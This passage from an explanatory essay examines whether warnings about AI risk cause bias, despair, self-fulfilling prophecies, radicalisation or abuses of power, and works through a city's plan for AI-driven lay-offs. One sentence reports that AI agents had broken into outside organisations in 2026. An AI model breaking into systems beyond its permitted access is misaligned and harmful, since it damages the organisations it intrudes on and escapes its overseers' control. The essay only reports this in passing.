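But not listing dangers can cause the opposite error. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, and asked how often each was the cause. When the diagram left out several major reasons, people should have raised the share for "all other problems" from about 8% to about 47%, but they raised it only to 14%. Listing causes separately can also make an estimate more accurate. Natural causes accounted for more than 90% of American deaths at the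 time, so the students who considered them one by one came closer to the truth.

The official can reduce the bias by unpacking the good outcome too. Firms might adopt AI slowly, displaced workers might find other jobs, or growth might pay for generous support. If considering these possibilities raises her support for "no serious upheaval" from 8 to 16, her estimate returns to 4/20, or 20%. She should also compare that estimate with how often similar events have happened.

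Hearing a case for danger seems to raise people's estimates of the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a discussion at Harvard of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the risk that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. Support theory could explain this, since newcomers had probably heard of fewer possibilities beforehand, but so could ordinary learning. The attendees had also chosen to come, so they may not have reacted as most people would.

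Bias probably doesn't fully explain pessimism about AI. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down guests' arguments on Lex Fridman's podcast. On extinction and employment, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, which evidence could in principle settle. Pessimists gave slightly more premises for each conclusion, 5.85 on average compared with 5.47 for optimists, perhaps because they felt they had more to prove. Extra premises strengthen a conclusion if each is a separate reason for it, but weaken it if all of them have to be true.

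### Ehrlich's famines

The biologist Paul Ehrlich is the standard example of a pessimist who was wrong. *The Population Bomb* (1968) opened by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere did kill people that decade, but probably a few million. Farmers had begun to plant new high-yielding crop varieties, and India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970.

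Ehrlich saw that the population was growing but did not foresee how much food the new crops would produce. Anyone might have made that mistake, but his certainty is harder to excuse. He wrote that the famines would come whatever emergency programmes governments began, and he supported a proposal to stop sending food to countries that seemed beyond saving. If governments had stopped sending food to India, they might have caused the famine he expected.

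One bad forecast doesn't discredit every warning, and optimists have made serious mistakes too. In October 1929, days before the stock market crashed, the economist Irving Fisher said share prices had reached what looked like a permanently high plateau. Critics of pessimism remember Ehrlich because he was wrong, just as critics of optimism remember Fisher. To learn whether gloomy forecasters do worse, researchers would have to collect forecasts before anyone knew the results.

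### When success looks like a false alarm

A disaster may also fail to happen because people prevented it. The better the precautions work, the less necessary they seem afterwards, which is known as the preparedness paradox.

The year-2000 computer problem is the usual example. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate ages, debts or delivery dates. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the problem had been a hoax. In one of the more serious failures, a computer at a hospital in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and about 150 of them received incorrect Down's syndrome test results.

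The economist John Quiggin argues that much of the spending was wasted. Italy, Russia and South Korea did far less than the United States or Britain and had few serious failures, and small businesses and schools that had barely prepared also had few. Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries relied less on old custom-built software and benefited from fixes suppliers had already made for other customers. Engineers had also seen unrepaired programs fail when they set the clocks forward in tests.

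Quiggin's comparison is good evidence that some of the spending achieved little, especially the checks on equipment that hardly used dates. It is much weaker evidence that banks could have left their old payment systems alone, because the places that did little had fewer such systems. The engineers' tests are more informative than the lack of serious trouble at New Year, since they showed what would have happened without repairs. Planners should look for tests like these beforehand if they want to know later whether they prevented something.

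The paradox can't excuse every false alarm. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that had infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey. The virus never spread far beyond the base, and it had disappeared there months before the vaccinations began, so they can't have stopped it, but they did cause several hundred cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can paralyse people. The paradox can't excuse Ehrlich's forecast either. New crops prevented many deaths, but he had said that no such effort could succeed.

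### Whether fear makes people give up

Fear of AI is common in the United States. In a 2026 survey by Chapman University, 51.9% of respondents feared that AI would harm the political process and 49.7% that it would harm the economy, according to Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear*. If fear generally made people give up, warnings about upheaval could do a lot of damage.

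Most of the evidence suggests that anticipation doesn't slide into pessimism. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published a meta-analysis of fear appeals, which are messages that try to persuade people by describing a danger. It covered 248 samples and 27,372 people. Compared with weaker messages or none, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. At that size, the typical person who saw a fear appeal would score higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired.

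Fear appeals worked better when they also told people that they could do what the message recommended and that it would help. The psychologist Kim Witte proposed an explanation in 1992. People who believe they can reduce a danger try to do so. Those who feel threatened but see nothing useful to do try to reduce their fear instead, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is propaganda. Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok re-examined the few experiments that had varied both the threat and people's confidence in the remedy, and found that threats changed behaviour only when that confidence was high. They are therefore more doubtful about fear appeals than Tannenbaum's average suggests.

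A 1965 experiment shows how little practical help it can take to get more people to act on a warning. Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students leaflets about tetanus, some more frightening than others, and urged them to get a free injection at the university's health service. Only about 3% did. Among students who also received a campus map, a list of times and a request to plan when they would go, about 28% did. The frightening leaflets changed students' attitudes more than the mild ones did, but had no clear advantage in getting them to the clinic.

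Studies of fear appeals mostly concern health, where the person in danger can usually do something alone, such as stop smoking. An office worker can't stop her industry from adopting AI. The research therefore supports warning her about lay-offs if the warning comes with something she can do, such as applying for a course. It is much less informative about the effects of telling her that civilisation may collapse.

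Direct evidence about AI is thin. *Factors Shaping Public Perception of the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2026) cites work by David Brougham and Jarrod Haar, who found that employees who thought smart technology could replace them were less committed to their employers, less satisfied with their careers and more likely to want to leave. This could reflect despair, but people in bad jobs may also be quicker to believe that a machine will replace them, and looking for another job is a sensible way to prepare for losing one. At the Harvard event, the share of people who thought reducing existential risk from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, so higher estimates of the danger did not make these people lose interest in reducing it. The survey didn't record whether anyone later acted on this view.

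### How a warning can come true

In a 1948 essay, the sociologist Robert Merton described an imaginary bank that is sound until a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true.

The depositors can be acting sensibly when they run. Suppose a bank owes them $100 million and has $10 million in cash and $90 million in loans to customers. The loans are normally worth their full value, but if the bank has to sell them in a hurry, it gets only 70 cents on the dollar, or $63 million. It can then pay out $73 million, so the last depositors in the queue get nothing. Anyone who expects the others to run does better by running first, even if she knows the rumour began as a lie.

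Merton pointed out that institutions can break the cycle, and he did not conclude that people should keep quiet about banks. About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933. The federal government began insuring deposits in 1934, and only nine insured banks failed that year. Depositors who knew they would get their money back had no reason to join a run.

A warning can fulfil itself only if people's reactions to it help cause the event. A warning that AI shares will crash could cause a crash by prompting investors to sell, whereas an earthquake warning can't cause an earthquake. Forecasts of job losses could affect employers and workers in opposite ways. A manager who reads that AI will soon do junior work might stop hiring juniors this year, before the technology can replace them. Students who read the same forecast might choose another profession, which would leave less competition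 for the remaining jobs. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. Demand for radiologists kept growing, so if students had followed his advice, hospitals would have faced a shortage.

A warning can also prevent the disaster it predicts. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) suggests that a strong enough argument that AI threatens humanity would probably lead people to avert the threat. He calls this a "persuasion paradox", because it makes the danger hard to establish in the usual way. In *Cautionary tales and a ray of hope*, the futurist David Wood (2024) tells stories of AI catastrophes and hopes they will prove to be "self-blocking prophecies". But people can believe a warning and still fail to act, for example if each company thinks its rivals would carry on without it. A warning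 is more likely to prevent the disaster if someone who believes it can also remove the danger.

### Whether technology executives radicalise people

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, whose framework links AI to grievances that can lead to violence, has blamed some of the danger on the industry's language. At an event in Washington in July 2026, he criticised "AI evangelism", in which executives describe AI as inevitable and say it will change everything. He said this can make vulnerable people desperate, according to The National's *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026). His criticism covers boasts as well as warnings, so an executive who promises to automate all office work could do as much harm as one who warns of human extinction.

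*Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) makes a similar case about executives' talk of catastrophe. Abrams argues that people who expect the end of the world may tolerate more risk and feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. She points to Islamic State, to white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse, and to the Zizians, a small group linked to six deaths whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity. These examples show that apocalyptic beliefs can accompany violence, but not how often they lead to it. Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans, or about 100 million adults, believed they were living in the end times, and almost none of them have attacked anyone.

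The attack on Sam Altman's home is the strongest single case for the theory. Before it, Daniel Moreno-Gama told podcast makers that AI would probably end the human race. *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* (Duffy, 2026) reports that he also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of murdering a health insurance executive. He had spent time in online groups about AI risks and posted in a forum run by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development. PauseAI disavowed the attack and said he was not a formal member. His fears resembled those some executives express, but he could have acquired them from the forums. The note left at Ron Gibson's home in Indianapolis was about data centres and didn't mention the end of the world.

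Survey evidence is suggestive at best. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) quotes a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults, but distrust of elites could cause both. PsyPost (2023) describes research in which populists' fear of social change and preference for unchecked leaders helped explain their greater openness to violence.

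Support for political violence has not clearly risen across the United States. In a University of California, Davis survey of more than 8,000 American adults, support for political violence and willingness to take part in it stayed largely stable between mid-2024 and mid-2025 (UC Davis Health, *Survey shows little shift in Americans’ views on political violence*, 2026). The same researchers have since released a paper whose title reports a decrease in support by mid-2026. This counts against the idea that talk about AI is radicalising the general public, but a survey can't rule out an effect on a few people. If such talk turned one adult in ten million into an attacker, there would be about 26 more attackers, and a sample of 8,000 would almost certainly include none of them.

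Violence against technology is also much older than these warnings. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", began his attacks in 1978. In *War Against Technology*, Lubrano (2026) mentions an arson attack by an anarchist cell in November 2025. Such groups have their own reasons for hating industrial society.

What people think they can do about a danger may matter more than how frightening it sounds. *Fueling the fire* (2026) analysed a survey of 1,713 American adults around the 2024 presidential election. PsyPost reports that among people who felt officials didn't care about their opinions, the angrier ones were more supportive of political violence and undemocratic behaviour. The survey didn't ask about AI and can't establish cause and effect, but it fits the research on fear appeals, in which a threat affects people differently depending on whether they have a useful response.

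Veilleux-Lepage's claim is therefore plausible for a few individuals, but nobody has shown that it is true. A better test would be to count threats against AI companies before and after prominent warnings, such as those from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the news, because AI agents had broken into outside organisations only weeks before.

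Even if warnings do have this effect, executives can't keep quiet, because the public needs to know about real dangers. Abrams wants them to be open about risks but to avoid "doomerism". That line is hard to draw, since one of her examples of alarming language is Altman's statement to the Senate that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", which is a mild warning. It would be more useful to ask executives to say what they want people to do about the danger, and to stop calling outcomes inevitable when a legislature could still prevent them.

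### Fear as an excuse for power

Between 1975 and 1977 Indira Gandhi ruled India under a state of emergency and jailed many of her opponents. In the second year officials sterilised about eight million people, many of them under threat of losing their jobs, housing or rations. Western governments and lenders had long pressed India to limit its population, partly because they feared the kind of famine Ehrlich predicted. That fear gave officials a respectable reason for treating people brutally, though it did not cause the emergency.

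Governments could use fear of AI in the same way. In one of Wood's fictional stories, a frightening scientific report leads governments to keep information from the public and set up a licensing authority, which has its own secret AI project and eventually orders nuclear strikes on rival projects. Each extension of power would seem reasonable to someone who was frightened enough.

Fear of AI's opponents can be just as convenient. After the attack on Altman's home, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, argued that irresponsible criticism of AI has real-world consequences. The News International's *Sam Altman recent attack raises fresh concerns about dark turn* reports that some of the company's technical staff objected publicly, including one who thought it was wrong to lump all critics together as "doomers". Veilleux-Lepage has complained that executives too often treat regulation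 as a concession to extremists. Abrams warns that the threat of violence could lead to political repression.

Police in Philadelphia were already watching lawful critics of data centres. Krištopaitytė (2026) makes a similar claim about a company in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*. If the claim is true, it matters a great deal whether the system looks for threats against staff or for lawful criticism, as police did in Philadelphia.

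The danger of misuse is a much stronger objection to some precautions than to others. Income support for laid-off workers gives a mayor little power over her opponents, while a database of AI's critics would give her a lot. A plan that legislators have debated in advance may be safer than one they write in a panic. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, within seven weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. Congress set 16 of the act's provisions to expire after four years, but made 14 of them permanent in 2006. An expiry date therefore offers limited protection unless someone also has to show that the danger still exists.

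### A city that may never need its plan

Philosophers and essayists disagree about how much weight gloomy forecasts deserve, and an example makes their differences clearer. Suppose a city has 300,000 workers, and its council thinks there is a 15% chance that AI will put 30,000 of them out of work at about the same time within ten years. For $5 million over the decade, the city could employ a small team to maintain agreements with colleges and employers, so that laid-off workers would find new jobs a month sooner on average. At $4,000 a month each, the 30,000 would earn an extra $120 million in total. The plan would break even if the chance of mass lay-offs were about 4%, so it would be worthwhile even if the council had started with an estimate of 5% and tripled it because of a vivid list of dangers.

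The plan will probably never be used. If it isn't, the council couldn't appeal to the preparedness paradox and credit the plan for a quiet decade, because the plan does nothing to prevent lay-offs. It would have to defend the spending as insurance.

Hans Jonas gave the best-known argument for listening to pessimists in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He thought people should give more weight to forecasts of doom than to forecasts of bliss, because modern technology can have vast and irreversible effects and nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence. He also recommended imagining distant harms vividly, since fear can show people what they value and might lose. He anticipated the preparedness paradox, and thought it would be unjust to mock people for raising an alarm that helped prevent the disaster.

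Jonas meant this rule for dangers on the scale of humanity's survival. Lay-offs in one city would be painful but recoverable, so the rule doesn't require the council to act. If the council followed it anyway, it would face Sunstein's objection that precautions carry risks too. News of the plan might frighten employers into leaving, so the council would need to consider probabilities after all. Jonas also wondered whether an autocratic government might be better at imposing the necessary sacrifices, which shows how easily his argument could serve someone who wants power.

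The physicist David Deutsch takes almost the opposite view. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation of how something works, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. Since nobody can foresee discoveries, prophets see coming problems but miss the solutions, which biases them towards pessimism. Ehrlich, whose lecture Deutsch attended as a schoolboy in 1971, is one of his examples. Deutsch believes that problems are inevitable but that people can solve them with enough knowledge. He calls avoiding everything not known to be safe "blind pessimism".

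Deutsch would probably call it prophecy to say which jobs the city will lose in ten years, because that depends on inventions nobody has made yet. But his argument still supports some preparation, because if problems are inevitable and hard to foresee, a city should have money in reserve and officials who can respond to surprises. On this view, the council should keep its agreements flexible and avoid training thousands of clerks for one trade. The weakness of his optimism is that it sets no deadline for solving problems. Someone may eventually work out how to create good jobs alongside AI, but laid-off clerks will need an income before then.

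Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, distinguishes between two kinds of optimism, expecting things to go well and resolving to make them go well whatever the odds. He calls the second "solutionism". One of his examples is the chemist William Crookes, who warned in 1898 that the world would run short of wheat because natural sources of nitrogen fertiliser were running out. Crookes shared Ehrlich's fear, but he gave chemists a specific task, which was to find a way of taking nitrogen from the air. Within fifteen years a German factory was doing so.

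Crawford's distinction allows the mayor to be honest without sounding defeated. She can say that there is a 15% chance of mass lay-offs and, independently, that the city intends to get people back to work if they happen. But the council can't decide how much to spend based on resolve alone. A mayor determined to protect every worker could bankrupt the city, so she would still need a forecast to choose between this plan and repairing the bridges.

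In *Hopeful Pessimism* (2025), the philosopher Mara van der Lugt defends pessimism itself. She argues that fatalism is the real danger and that pessimists don't have to be fatalists. People can refuse to assume that things will improve and still hope, because the future is uncertain and some things are worth fighting for even if the fight may fail. Optimism can also be cruel if it makes people who suffer feel they have only themselves to blame. She is thinking particularly of climate activists, many of whom keep working without expecting to succeed.

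In the city, this would mean not promising laid-off workers that everyone who retrains will find a good job. Some won't, and a false promise would make it harder for them to trust the council later. Van der Lugt gives the best answer to the fear that bad news must lead to despair. But if people should act whether or not they expect to succeed, it is hard to say when they should stop. That may suit an activist who spends her own time on a cause, but a council spending taxpayers' money should be ready to drop a plan that doesn't work.

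### Signs of preparation and signs of pessimism

A person who is preparing can usually say how likely the danger is. The prediction that "mass lay-offs are coming" can never be proved wrong, because the lay-offs could always come next year. If the council publishes its 15% estimate and revises it every January, residents can see whether the council lowers it after good news as well as raising it after bad. They would have reason to distrust an estimate that only rises, though it could still be right.

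The calculation should include benefits too. AI might bring new firms to the city or make its public services cheaper, and the extra tax revenue could help pay for the plan. Bales could set AI's benefits aside in his study, but a council that left them out of its budget would overestimate the danger and might turn away employers it needs.

A plan should also say when it will end. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the 1976 swine flu programme for the US government, criticised officials for treating making a vaccine and using it as a single decision. They could have stored the vaccine and waited to see whether the virus spread. The council could similarly agree now to close its team if employment in the city's exposed occupations keeps pace with other jobs for five years. Without such a condition, the team's members would have a reason to keep finding new dangers.

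The most useful sign may be whether each warning comes with an action. The council could tell colleges to reserve places, advise workers to keep a record of their skills, or ask employers to give three months' notice of large cuts. If it can't think of anything anyone could do about a danger, it may still need to study it, but it has little to gain from frightening people with it.
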